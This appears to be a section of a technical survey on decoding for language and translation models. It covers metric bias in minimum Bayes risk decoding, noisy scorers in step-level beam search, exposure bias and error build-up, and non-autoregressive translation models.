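For some kinds of answer, the comparisons are unnecessary. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) maps a language model's answers to structured objects and calculates the best object directly, often in time proportional to the number of samples. For example, if the answers are numbers and the loss is the squared error, the best answer is their average. The average can be better than any of the samples, but the ordinary method has to choose one of them.

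### Bias towards the chosen metric

Minimum Bayes risk decoding tends to favor outputs that score well because of flaws in its utility function. *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues, 2026) measured this for English-German translation with 256 candidates, each compared with up to 256 samples. The table gives the change from a baseline that used the same sampling method without minimum Bayes risk selection.

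| Utility, with 256 samples | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | +0.9 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| COMET | −0.5 | +8.0 | +3.3 |
| BLEURT | −1.4 | +2.0 | +7.4 |

Each metric improved most when it was also the utility. Choosing outputs by COMET also raised BLEURT, and vice versa, which suggests that part of the gain was real. But both are neural metrics and may miss some of the same errors, and BLEU fell in both cases. With only four samples for comparison, using BLEURT as the utility lowered BLEU by 2.6 points.

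Soetedjo and colleagues argue that larger pools give the decoder more opportunity to exploit the metric, but their results suggest that the benefits outweigh this. When they increased the number of comparison samples from 4 to 256 with COMET as the utility, BLEU rose from 21.9 to 22.7 and BLEURT also improved. As a remedy, they propose treating the table of pairwise scores as a mixture of broad agreement and noise, and using a matrix technique called singular value decomposition to keep only the strongest patterns before the decoder chooses an output. This worked well with neural metrics but less well with metrics based on matching words. Another option is to combine several metrics in the utility.

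The bias matters for comparisons between systems. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) published automatic scores for an annual translation competition in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*. They warned that a ranking based on these scores might favour systems that use minimum Bayes risk decoding or choose outputs with a quality metric. The official ranking relied on human judges.

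Metrics may also be too crude to choose between strong translations. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) tested whether metrics that need no reference could find the translation that humans rated highest among eight from different systems in that competition. On English-Chinese, the metrics succeeded for 14% to 18% of the texts, compared with 12.5% for random choice. Language models that compared two translations at a time did better. Gemini 3.5 Flash, answering without extended reasoning, found the best translation for 20% of the Chinese texts and 36% of the Russian ones.

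These pairwise judgements require many calls to the judge. Wu and colleagues ask about each pair twice, once in each order, because the judge's answer can depend on which translation comes first. Comparing all 16 candidates for a text would take 240 calls. They reduce this to 142 by choosing a winner from each of two groups of eight and then comparing each winner with the other group.

### Searching over reasoning steps

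Large language models often solve problems in written steps, and beam search can operate on whole steps instead of tokens. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) tested this on 5,975 questions from ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. With a beam width of k, the model writes k possible next steps for each of the k partial solutions. A scorer rates the resulting k² candidates, and the search keeps the k highest-rated. At width 1, the model writes one solution, with no selection.

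Dalal and colleagues ask how many candidates a scorer can handle before its mistakes dominate. Suppose a pool of n candidates contains one correct step and n − 1 wrong ones. The correct step is better by a quality gap D, and the scorer adds independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation s to each candidate's score.

1. The chance that a particular wrong step gets a noise bonus above t is roughly exp(−t²/2s²).
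2. Among n − 1 wrong steps, about (n − 1) × exp(−t²/2s²) get a bonus that large. This number is 1 when t = s√(2 ln(n − 1)), so the luckiest wrong step gets a bonus of about that size.
3. The correct step is a single candidate, so its average bonus is 0. It stays ahead of the luckiest wrong step, on average, if D > s√(2 ln(n − 1)).
4. Solving for n gives the largest useful pool:

n = 1 + exp(D²/2s²)

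If D/s is 2.33, the largest useful pool has about 16 candidates, which corresponds to width 4. If D/s is 1, the pool has fewer than three candidates, so even width 2 is too much. If D/s is 3, it has about 91, enough for width 9. A modest improvement in the scorer therefore allows a much wider search. The approximation in step 2 is cautious for small pools, since it puts the best of 15 random draws 2.33s above average when the actual figure is about 1.74s.

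Dalal and colleagues compared two scorers. One was the model's own perplexity over the prompt and all the steps so far, where lower is better. The other was a process reward model, a separate model trained to judge whether a step is correct. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Model | Perplexity, width 1 → 4 | Change | Trained step scorer, width 1 → 4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
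| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3 → 71.4 | +0.1 | 71.7 → 75.1 | +3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7 → 54.3 | −5.4 | 59.2 → 65.4 | +6.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4 → 38.5 | −3.9 | 42.3 → 51.2 | +8.9 |

Perplexity depends on the average log-probability per token, so it already includes a form of length normalisation, and the losses can't come simply from a preference for short outputs. On one biology question, the search chose a wrong path scoring −3.041 over a correct one scoring −3.050. Across 2,770 selections in that subject, the two best candidates were less than 0.1 apart in 44% of cases, so perplexity often gave little basis for choosing between them.

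The losses are less certain than the lack of benefit, because their standard errors are large relative to their size. At width 4, Llama lost 5.4 points with a standard error of 3.4, and Mistral lost 3.9 points with a standard error of 2.7.

Noise alone also doesn't fully explain a loss. In the model behind the formula, the correct step has at least a small advantage, so the scorer picks it more than one time in n, while a random pick from the same pool would be correct exactly one time in n. A noisy scorer should therefore waste computation but be no less accurate than picking at random. If the losses are real, perplexity probably favours some wrong steps systematically, for instance because they are fluent and predictable.

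Dalal and colleagues did not measure D or s, so 2.33 is only the value that would be consistent with a useful width of 4. They tested models with 7 or 8 billion parameters at widths of up to 4, because a run on one subject at width 4 took about a week on one graphics processor. All three models scored highest at width 4 with the trained scorer, so the experiments did not reach the width at which the formula predicts that a good scorer will fail too.

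## Do errors build up when a model continues its own text?

Changing the score, as in the previous section, changes which output a decoder picks but not how the model's own mistakes affect its later predictions. Suppose a model trained by teacher forcing has seen thousands of sentences that begin "she went". In use, it writes "she want" instead, a beginning that hardly ever occurs in its training data, so it has learned little about which token should come next. If this makes another mistake more likely, each mistake moves the text further from the training data, and errors build up.

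Exposure bias therefore comes from training, while length bias and label bias come from how token probabilities combine into the score of a whole output. Researchers can detect the latter two without generating text. Kulikov and colleagues, for example, cut human translations short and found early endings that scored too high. To detect exposure bias, researchers have to compare how well a model continues true text with how well it continues its own.

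### A small chance of error at every token

Yann LeCun gave the best-known argument for error build-up in a 2023 debate, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". If every token has a probability e of being a mistake, an output of n tokens contains no mistakes with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

For e = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. For 10,000 tokens, it is about 1 in 22,000.

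The argument assumes that mistakes are independent, that a mistake on any token ruins the output, and that the model never corrects a mistake later.

The formula would hold even without exposure bias, when a model is just as accurate on its own text as on true text, because a constant risk of error still adds up over a long output. With exposure bias, e would rise after each mistake, and long outputs would fail more often than the formula predicts.

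Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the same formula into a case for optimism. Solving it for the length H at which the chance of success falls to s gives

H = ln s / ln(1 − e)

A model with an error rate of 1% per step has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps successfully. At the same chance of success, it can complete 693 steps with an error rate of 0.1% and 6,931 with 0.01%. Improving accuracy from 99% to 99.9% therefore makes the model reliable for ten times as many steps, although the gain looks negligible on a one-step test.

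Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reject the assumption that every token matters equally. They divide an output into k key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, and n − k others that grammar and the nearby words largely determine:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

By one measurement, only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend strongly on distant context. An output of 1,000 tokens would then contain about 90 such tokens. If each has an independent error rate of 0.001 and errors in the other tokens do no harm, the chance of success is 0.999⁹⁰, or about 0.91. If an error in any of the 1,000 tokens caused failure, it would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

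Most of that gain comes from treating mistakes on the other 910 tokens as harmless. If the model still averaged one serious mistake per 1,000 tokens, and all of them fell on key tokens, each key token would have an error rate of 1/90 and the chance of success would again be 0.37. If key tokens remain 9% of the output, the chance of success also still falls exponentially with length, because k grows in proportion to n. The decline slows only if k grows more slowly than n. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that it does, and that k may even stop growing, since a whole book may depend on a limited number of decisions. If k stopped at 90, an output of 10,000 tokens would have the same 0.91 chance of success as one of 1,000. Arbuzov and colleagues based this argument on other people's studies and acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

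Measured success can fall more slowly than the simple formula predicts. *LongProc* (Ye, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tasks with a fixed procedure, such as tracing a route between cities, at three output lengths. Llama-3.1-8B scored 29.7 out of 100 on outputs of about 500 tokens, 20.7 at 2,000 and 5.3 at 8,000. If the model succeeds on 29.7% of 500-token outputs, the formula predicts that it will succeed on 0.297⁴ of 2,000-token outputs, which is less than 1%. The comparison is rough because the mix of tasks changes with length and some tasks give partial credit. An average also declines slowly when it combines easy cases, which the model nearly always gets right, with hard ones that it fails at any length. Ye and colleagues also found more mistakes in the later parts of long outputs, so the error rate was not constant.

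### Two measurements that disagree

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, tested the problem directly. They trained a 16-layer Transformer on Wikipedia articles and gave it the first 20 tokens of an article it had not seen. The next 20 to 60 tokens came either from the real article or from the model, and the model then wrote 20 more. He and colleagues compared the quality of those last 20 tokens:

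EB-M = (score after a true prefix) / (score after the model's own prefix)

A ratio above 1 means the model writes better after true text. If errors build up, the ratio should rise as the prefix gets longer. On five automatic measures of quality and variety, no ratio exceeded 1.008, and none rose by more than 0.006 between prefix lengths of 20 and 60 tokens.

Human ratings, on a scale from 0 to 5, were similar. With 20-token prefixes, average quality was 3.74 after true prefixes and 3.72 after model-written ones. With 60-token prefixes, the averages were 3.61 and 3.59. Ratings of how well the continuation fitted its context fell more after model-written prefixes, by about 3%, but this gap did not clearly grow with prefix length either. Raters may also have marked down good continuations because the model-written text before them was poor.

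EB-M doesn't measure whether the model gives the right probabilities after a particular prefix. Measuring that requires the true probabilities, which nobody knows for human writing, so He and colleagues treated one trained model as the source of "true" text and trained a smaller model on its samples. Their second ratio, EB-C, is the average distance between the two models' next-token probabilities after the smaller model's own text, divided by the average distance after "true" text. It lay between 1.00 and 1.03 and did not rise with length.

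He and colleagues also constructed a tiny model with severe exposure bias. Suppose the true text consists of two letters, each equally likely to be A or B. The model starts with A 90% of the time and, after an A, writes another A 90% of the time. (The paper prints 50% for the second A, but its results require 90% or 10%.) The model's probabilities are off by 0.4 after an A and correct after a B. True text starts with A half the time, which gives an average error of 0.2. The model's own text starts with A 90% of the time, which gives an average error of 0.36, so EB-C is 0.36 / 0.2 = 1.8. They argue that training is unlikely to produce such a model, because a model that often writes A has probably seen A often and should have learned well what follows it.

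Badly damaged text did cause harm. When He and colleagues shuffled the words of the true prefix, EB-M rose to between 1.06 and 1.10 and EB-C to almost 1.9. But the harm faded as the model wrote more text after the shuffled prefix. They suggest that this ability to recover may stop ordinary mistakes from building up.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) reached the opposite conclusion in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, using a method from imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert. A self-driving car trained only on an expert's driving may fail to recover after drifting towards the kerb, because the expert never drifted and so never demonstrated a recovery. In language generation, the text so far corresponds to the car's position, and the next token corresponds to its next move.

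Let ε be the average error per token on true text, measured as the gap between the expert's and the model's log-probabilities. Over T tokens of its own text, the model's total error R lies between two limits:

Tε ≤ R ≤ T²ε

At the lower limit, the model does as well on its own text as on true text. At the upper limit, the worst case, early mistakes disrupt everything that follows. Arora and colleagues define excess error as the percentage by which R exceeds Tε.

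They tested the smallest version of GPT-2 on 20,000 Wikipedia prompts of 50 tokens, which it continued to a total length of up to 512 tokens. The expert was a copy of GPT-2 that they had trained further on Wikipedia. The table gives each decoder's excess error and the share of its four-token sequences that repeat earlier ones.

| Decoder | Excess error | Repeated sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 61% | 90% |
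| Beam search, width 5 | 70% | 81% |
| Sampling | 39% | 19% |
| Sampling with flattened probabilities | 25% | 16% |
| Human text | – | 3% |

Excess error grew almost in proportion to length, so total error grew faster than length. Arora and colleagues describe this growth as nearly quadratic, but total error stayed far below the worst case. An excess of 70% makes the total 1.7 times the lower limit, whereas the upper limit at 512 tokens is 512 times the lower limit.

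Perplexity, the standard measure of a language model, does not capture this accumulation because researchers compute it on true text. In these tests, log perplexity had a correlation of 0.9997 with error per token on true text but only 0.40 with error per token on the model's own text. A model's perplexity can therefore improve without the model getting better at continuing its own text.

The choice of decoder explains part of the disagreement. He and colleagues used sampling, which produces text closer to the training data than greedy and beam search do, since those tend to produce loops. Length also matters, because most of their tests ended at 80 tokens. If excess error rises steadily to 39% over 512 tokens, it would be only about 6% at that point.

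The "expert" is a weak point in both studies. Arora and colleagues' expert was trained on ordinary Wikipedia text, so its probabilities after a sentence has repeated ten times may be no more reliable than those of the model under test. Their results also do not show that exposure bias causes the repetition. The model may assign loops high probability for other reasons, in which case the loops may cause the excess error.

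### Enough data, or too small a model

The goal of training is to raise the probability of true sentences. By the chain rule, the probability of a sentence is a product of factors, each of which depends on the true preceding tokens. *Generalization in Generation* (Schmidt, 2019) concludes that this goal therefore requires teacher forcing, which means training the model to predict each token from the true text before it. A model that matched the true distribution perfectly would write text just like its training data, so there would be no mismatch between the text it was trained on and the text it continues.

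Schmidt describes exposure bias as poor generalisation, meaning that the model performs badly on text that differs from its training examples. Ordinary likelihood tests miss some kinds of generalisation that matter. If a test set contains neither a sensible new sentence nor a nonsensical one, giving the same probability to either lowers the score equally.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, provide a mathematical version of this distinction. They compare the distribution of whole outputs from the trained model with the true distribution, using a measure D² (the squared Hellinger distance) that is 0 when the two are identical. If one of the candidate models is exactly right, an earlier result guarantees, with probability 1 − δ, that ordinary next-token training on n examples achieves

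D² ≤ 2 ln(number of candidate models / δ) / n

With a million candidates, 100,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the limit is about 0.0004. The formula does not include output length, so the same limit applies to outputs of 10 tokens and of 10,000.

The guarantee fails when the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters gives the true distribution. This is probably true of a small model trained on all the text on the internet. Let H be the output length and suppose the best available model has a D² of at most ε². Rohatgi and colleagues construct cases in which ordinary training picks a model whose D² is at least a constant times Hε², up to a fixed maximum, so the error can grow in proportion to the length even though a much better model is available.

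They then prove that changing the loss cannot fully solve this. For any method that trains by adding up separate losses for each token, there is a problem on which the error is at least cH times the best achievable, where c is a constant. But in the problem used in the proof, the best achievable D² is only 2⁻ᴴ. At 100 tokens, that is about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and a number 100 times as large is still far too small to notice. The construction also gives each position its own parameters, whereas real language models share parameters across positions. These methods therefore have a limit in principle, but the theorem does not show that errors in a working system must grow noticeably.

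A method that compares whole outputs instead of single tokens avoids this growth in error, but it is far too slow for practical use because it has to search for the model that does best when compared with every rival model. Rohatgi and colleagues also show that, under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient method can eliminate almost all of this growth, even for a simple class of models.

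### Hallucination on unfamiliar text

Exposure bias can look harmless when a model is tested on text like its training data. In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) trained German-English models on medical texts and tested them on medical texts, software manuals, laws, subtitles and the Koran. They counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. Hallucinations made up 1% to 2% of the translations on medical texts and 33% to 35% on the other texts. For example, a model translated a German line warning the reader not to listen to those who deny the truth as "Do not drive or use machines", a warning typical of medicine leaflets.

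To find out why, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the correct translation with those it gave to a random medical sentence of the same length. On unfamiliar text, the model gave the correct translation higher probabilities only for the first few tokens. After that, it gave the two about the same probability per token. Once a translation had started like a medicine leaflet, ignoring the source hardly lowered its probability.

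This can also cause wide-beam degradation. Like the copied source sentences that Ott and colleagues studied, a hallucination starts with improbable tokens and continues with probable ones. A wide beam is therefore more likely to keep its start and eventually select it as the output, even if it isn't short.

Wang and Sennrich then trained their models further with minimum risk training, which uses the model's own translations. The table covers models with label smoothing and shows their BLEU on unfamiliar text, with the share of hallucinations in brackets.

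| Training | Width 1 | Width 4 | Width 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 10.6 (27%) | 11.2 (33%) | 9.4 (39%) |
| Then minimum risk training | 11.3 (24%) | 12.0 (26%) | 10.9 (32%) |

Widening the beam from 4 to 50 lowered BLEU by 1.8 points before minimum risk training and by 1.1 points after it. The improvement fits the idea that exposure bias contributes to both problems, but minimum risk training also changes the training objective by rewarding high BLEU for whole translations. The experiment can't separate the effect of that objective from the effect of training on the model's own text. About a quarter of the width-4 translations were still hallucinations after the training, so exposure bias may explain only a small part of the problem.

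### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Newer evidence comes from chat models, whose context contains their own earlier answers. Sinha and colleagues designed a simple task that requires no planning or knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns each five-letter word in a set a number from −99 to 99. At every turn, the user names a word, and the model must add its number to a running total.

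All but the smallest models were almost perfect at the first turn. But when the models answered without writing out any reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that chance would have taken 69 turns to fall below 50%, so the error rate rose during the task. Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn by whether the model added the right number to its previous total, whatever that total was, so carrying a wrong total forward does not fully explain the rise.

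The decline could come from the growing length of the conversation or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with answers containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone lowered their accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history increased, an effect they call self-conditioning.

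Accuracy fell less with length in larger models. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct. But greater size did not reduce self-conditioning, and accuracy still fell when the history contained errors. This may be because the models have learned to continue text in the most likely way, and a record full of wrong sums is likely to continue with more wrong sums. If so, the model is following the pattern in its context correctly, and a better predictor of text would not necessarily make fewer mistakes. This explanation differs from the classic account of exposure bias, in which the model fails because its own text is unlike the text it was trained on.

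Sinha and colleagues also tested a sliding window that gave Gemma3-12B only its most recent turns. The shorter the window, the longer the model stayed accurate. This works here because the task requires only the latest total, but it would fail on a task that depends on information from the beginning. Deleting old turns shortens the context as well as removing errors, so the experiment with altered histories is better evidence that the errors themselves do harm.

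The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models wrote out their reasoning before each answer. At turn 100, they were about as accurate with an entirely wrong history as with a correct one. Reasoning also let models do far more within a single turn. Models as large as DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers at once without it. When reasoning was used, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120. If every step had the same independent chance of error, GPT-5's result would imply about one mistake in 10,000 steps.

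The evidence from more realistic tasks is only suggestive. Sinha and colleagues read failed attempts by AI agents on three benchmarks and judged that 20% of the failures in answering research questions, 33% in online shopping and 48% in simulated household tasks resembled self-conditioning. An agent might, for example, keep rephrasing the same unsuccessful search. The researchers did not alter the histories in these tasks, so an agent may have repeated itself because it didn't know what else to try.

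### How long a task can current models complete?

The usual measure is the time horizon used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, fits a curve to a model's chance of success at different task lengths, and finds the length at which that chance is 50% (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). It updated the results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a human about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months.

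The figure of a week is approximate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated earlier METR results and found that plausible errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though the doubling time changed by less than 10%.

Horizons measure human time rather than tokens, so they don't give a value for e. But they are hard to reconcile with the simple formula. Suppose an agent writes a million tokens during such a task. If it couldn't recover from mistakes, it would need to average only one per 1.4 million tokens to have a 50% chance of success. Agents probably make many mistakes and repair them, for instance when a program they wrote fails a test.

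Models probably find it harder to recover from a mistake when nothing reveals it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, a task with no automatic check, and that METR staff judged none of the designs useful. Poor judgement by the models could explain that result even if errors did not build up.

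### Training on the model's own text

Scheduled sampling is the remedy closest to ordinary training. At random positions, it replaces the true preceding token with the model's own prediction, so the model learns to continue after its mistakes. However, the targets still come from the true sentence. If that sentence is "she went home" and the model predicts "home" as the second word, it is then trained to predict "home" again as the third, so it learns to write "she home home".

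Schmidt tested scheduled sampling on a million sentences from books. The table shows the average negative log-probability of a sentence, where lower is better, for a model that also conditions each sentence on a random vector.

| Tokens eligible for replacement | Training sentences | New sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.86 | 52.66 |
| 1% | 48.11 | 52.60 |
| 5% | 48.38 | 52.69 |
| 10% | 49.02 | 52.89 |

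A 1% share made the model slightly worse on its training sentences and slightly better on new ones, as a technique against overfitting would. The benefit disappeared with larger shares. These figures can't show whether exposure bias decreased, because they measure how well the model predicts true text when the preceding text is also true.

Minimum risk training works with complete outputs. For each source sentence, the model samples several translations (four in Wang and Sennrich's experiments), and each receives a loss Δ, such as 1 minus its BLEU score. Training then minimises the expected loss:

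risk = P(y₁) × Δ(y₁) + … + P(y₄) × Δ(y₄)

The probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1 over the samples. If two samples have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and losses of 0.7 and 0.3, the risk is 0.54. Swapping the probabilities lowers it to 0.46, so training moves probability towards the better translation.

The benefit depends on the text used for testing. Wang and Sennrich measured a gain of 0.5 BLEU points on a standard set of translated talks. The models trained on medical texts gained 0.5 to 0.8 points on unfamiliar text but showed no clear gain on medical text, where one score rose by 0.1 and the other fell by 0.1. A developer who tested only on familiar text could easily conclude that the method was useless.

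Adversarial training also uses the model's own text. A second network learns to tell the model's output from true text, and the model learns to make the two harder to tell apart. He et al. measured EB-C for one such system, ScratchGAN, and most of the values were below 1, so it predicted better after its own text than after true text. By this measure, the system had no exposure bias. Its developers acknowledge, however, that it wrote worse text than a model trained with teacher forcing, so removing the mismatch is of little use if the model predicts worse overall.

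Reinforcement learning is now the most common way to train models on their own outputs. The model writes an answer, and training makes that answer more probable if it earns a high reward. The Qwen3 reasoning models that resisted self-conditioning had been trained this way, which may have taught them to aim for a correct result instead of a likely continuation. Another possible explanation is that their software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so each new calculation starts afresh, and in the samples that Sinha and colleagues inspected, the models did not refer back to their earlier answers. Telling Gemma3 models to check their previous total before each turn helped at first, until the extra text filled their context. The same instruction made almost no difference to the Qwen3 reasoning models, which often made mistakes in the check itself.

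Training a model to continue from its own outputs doesn't remove the limit that Rohatgi and colleagues proved, either. Their theorem also covers Forward, an imitation learning method that trains each step on the situations that the model's earlier steps have produced. Forward still scores each step separately, which is enough to make the error grow with length in their construction.

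## Do parallel translation models escape the wide-beam problem?

The simplest version of Gu and colleagues' parallel model fixes a length and then takes the most probable word at each position, so it needs no beam. It can't make search errors at that length, and it never compares short outputs with long ones. However, the words often don't fit together, and most remedies bring back either search or a comparison between lengths.

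### The cost of independent words

Suppose that half of the German translations of "Thank you" in the training data are "Danke schön" and the other half are "Vielen Dank". A model that predicts the two words independently can learn only how often each word occurs at each position. It gives a probability of 0.5 to both "Danke" and "Vielen" as the first word, and to both "schön" and "Dank" as the second. Each of the four combinations has a probability of 0.25, so half of the probability goes to the mixtures "Danke Dank" and "Vielen schön". If a text contained ten such phrases, only about one in 1,000 translations sampled from the model would have all ten right.

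Even the mode can mix words from different translations. Suppose "Danke schön" makes up 40% of the translations, and "Vielen Dank" and "Besten Dank" make up 30% each. If the model predicts each word independently, the most probable first word is "Danke" (0.4) and the most probable second word is "Dank" (0.6), so its most probable output is "Danke Dank", with probability 0.24. No real translation gets more than 0.18. The output is wrong even though the decoder has found the mode exactly and the mode has the right length.

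These mixtures often show up as repeated words. One of Gu and colleagues' examples contains "Realität Realität" ("reality reality"). Their basic model translated about 15 times as fast as an autoregressive model with a beam of 4, but it scored 17.4 BLEU from English to German, compared with 23.5 for the autoregressive model.

### Making the words agree

One remedy is to train the parallel model on the outputs of an autoregressive model, the teacher, instead of on human translations. This technique, called distillation, works because the teacher always translates "Thank you" the same way, which gives each position a consistent target. Distillation added about 5 BLEU points in Gu and colleagues' tests, and it raised the one-pass BLEU score of Ghazvininejad and colleagues' Mask-Predict model from 10.6 to 18.1.

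Distillation also affects which outputs the parallel model learns to imitate. Gu and colleagues trained their model on the teacher's greedy outputs and got similar results with beam search outputs. The model therefore learns from translations that a limited search found, rather than from the teacher's most probable outputs, many of which might have been empty.

Another remedy is to refine the translation in rounds. In one of Ghazvininejad and colleagues' examples, the first round produced "The departure of the French combat completed completed on 20 November." The decoder kept "The", "20", "November" and the full stop, then masked the other eight tokens and predicted them again, producing "The departure of French combat troops was completed on 20 November." Fixing a few words can determine which of several possible translations the model produces. Once the decoder has kept "Danke", for example,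 the model can predict "schön" with confidence.

The table shows the effect from English to German.

| Rounds | BLEU | Repeated words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.1 | 16.7% |
| 2 | 22.9 | 5.4% |
| 3 | 25.0 | 2.0% |
| 4 | 25.9 | 1.1% |

After ten rounds, the score reached 27.0, compared with 27.7 for an autoregressive model of the same size.

However, refinement makes search errors possible again, because the words the decoder keeps in one round influence those it predicts in the next. In *Inference Strategies for Machine Translation with Conditional Masking*, Kreutzer, Foster and Cherry (2020) describe one version of the method, in which the decoder never masks a kept word again, as a form of greedy search. In each round, the decoder keeps the words that look best at that point, even though a different choice might have led to a more probable sentence.

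### Choosing among lengths

Mask-Predict must predict a translation's length before generating any words, and its top prediction matched the length of the human translation for only 16.1% of the English-German test sentences. Ghazvininejad and colleagues therefore used it to translate each sentence at several of the most probable lengths and kept the version with the highest average log-probability per token.

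| Lengths tried | Human translation's length among them | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.1% | 26.6 |
| 3 | 43.1% | 27.1 |
| 5 | 62.2% | 27.0 |
| 7 | 75.5% | 26.7 |
| 9 | 83.8% | 26.4 |

This resembles wide-beam degradation, because trying more lengths can only raise the model's score for its output, yet the translations got worse beyond about four lengths. The right length was among the candidates more often, but the decoder increasingly chose a different one. When Ghazvininejad and colleagues supplied the length of the human translation, the BLEU score was 27.3.

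The average log-probability already includes length normalisation, so that correction was not enough. Ghazvininejad and colleagues suspect that overly short outputs still score too well because the length is fixed before the model generates the words. If there is room for only eight words of a twelve-word translation, the model can choose eight words with high probability and leave out the rest. The researchers tried giving more weight to more probable lengths, but this favoured the most probable length too strongly and lowered quality.

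BLEU fell by 0.7 points when the number of candidate lengths rose from three to nine, a small loss compared with the collapse of autoregressive models at very wide beams. The nine candidates were also the lengths to which the model assigned the highest probability, so an empty output was very unlikely to be among them.

How the decoder updates its scores also matters. Kreutzer and colleagues compared a decoder that updates the words and scores at every position in every round with one that updates only the masked positions. The second did increasingly better as the number of candidate lengths rose above two, probably because the model is trained to predict only masked words, so its scores for unmasked words are less reliable.

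Another option is to have a different model choose among the candidate translations. Gu and colleagues sampled many predictions of how many German words each English word should produce, generated a translation from each, and kept the one to which the autoregressive teacher assigned the highest probability. From English to German, the score rose from 17.7 BLEU without this step to 18.7 with 10 samples and 19.2 with 100. On a smaller development set, about 1,000 samples were enough to beat the teacher's own translations. More candidates helped even though autoregressive models tend to assign higher probability to short outputs, possibly because the parallel model rarely generated any that were much too short.

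Some parallel models don't choose a length in advance. They predict more positions than they need, and the decoder then removes repeated symbols and special blanks. *Improving Fluency of Non-Autoregressive Machine Translation* (2020) applies beam search to such a model. Widening the beam from 1 to 5 added at least 3 BLEU points, and a beam of 20 matched greedy search with an autoregressive model. But the beam search scored candidates using a separate language model, the proportion of blanks and the number of blanks at the end, as well as the model's probabilities. A brief manual check suggested that these additions reduced several common faults, including overly short translations, so the gain from a wider beam doesn't show that the model's own probabilities are free of length bias.

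### A graph of possible translations

*Directed Acyclic Transformer for Non-Autoregressive Machine Translation* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) describes a parallel model that can represent several translations without mixing them. The model predicts words at many more positions than the translation needs, usually eight times the length of the source sentence. For each position, it also predicts which later position should come next. These predictions, called links, turn the positions into a graph. A translation is a path from the first position to the last, and the decoder skips every position not on the path.

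The model makes all of these predictions in one pass. Let w(a, y) be the probability of word y at position a, and l(a, b) the probability of the link from position a to position b. A path through positions a₁, a₂, …, a_M that produces the words y₁, y₂, …, y_M has the probability

P(y, a | x) = w(a₁, y₁) × l(a₁, a₂) × w(a₂, y₂) × … × l(a_M₋₁, a_M) × w(a_M, y_M)

Different paths can produce the same words, so the probability of a translation is the sum over all of them:

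P(y | x) = Σₐ P(y, a | x)

In this small graph for "Thank you", each position has only one possible word, so only the links matter.

| Position | Word | Links to later positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (start) | 2 (0.8), 3 (0.2) |
| 2 | Danke | 4 (0.3), 5 (0.3), 7 (0.4) |
| 3 | Vielen | 6 (1.0) |
| 4 | schön | 7 (1.0) |
| 5 | schön | 7 (1.0) |
| 6 | Dank | 7 (1.0) |
| 7 | (end) | – |

The graph contains four paths and three translations.

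| Translation | Paths | Probability of best path | Total probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danke | 1–2–7 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Danke schön | 1–2–4–7 and 1–2–5–7 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Vielen Dank | 1–3–6–7 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

"Danke Dank" is impossible because no link leads from "Danke" to "Dank". The most probable translation is "Danke schön", but the most probable path produces "Danke", because "Danke schön" divides its probability between two paths.

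The Directed Acyclic Transformer is trained to maximise the total probability of each human translation over all the paths that can produce it, so it can store alternative translations at different positions. This greatly reduces the need for distillation. When trained on human translations from English to German, it scored 26.6 BLEU, compared with 11.8 for a plain parallel model and 28.1 for an autoregressive one.

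But the graph also brings back two features of autoregressive models. Each path runs from left to right, and the link to the last position ends the translation, as EOS does. At every position, this link competes with links to more words. A direct link from the first position to the last would produce an empty translation.

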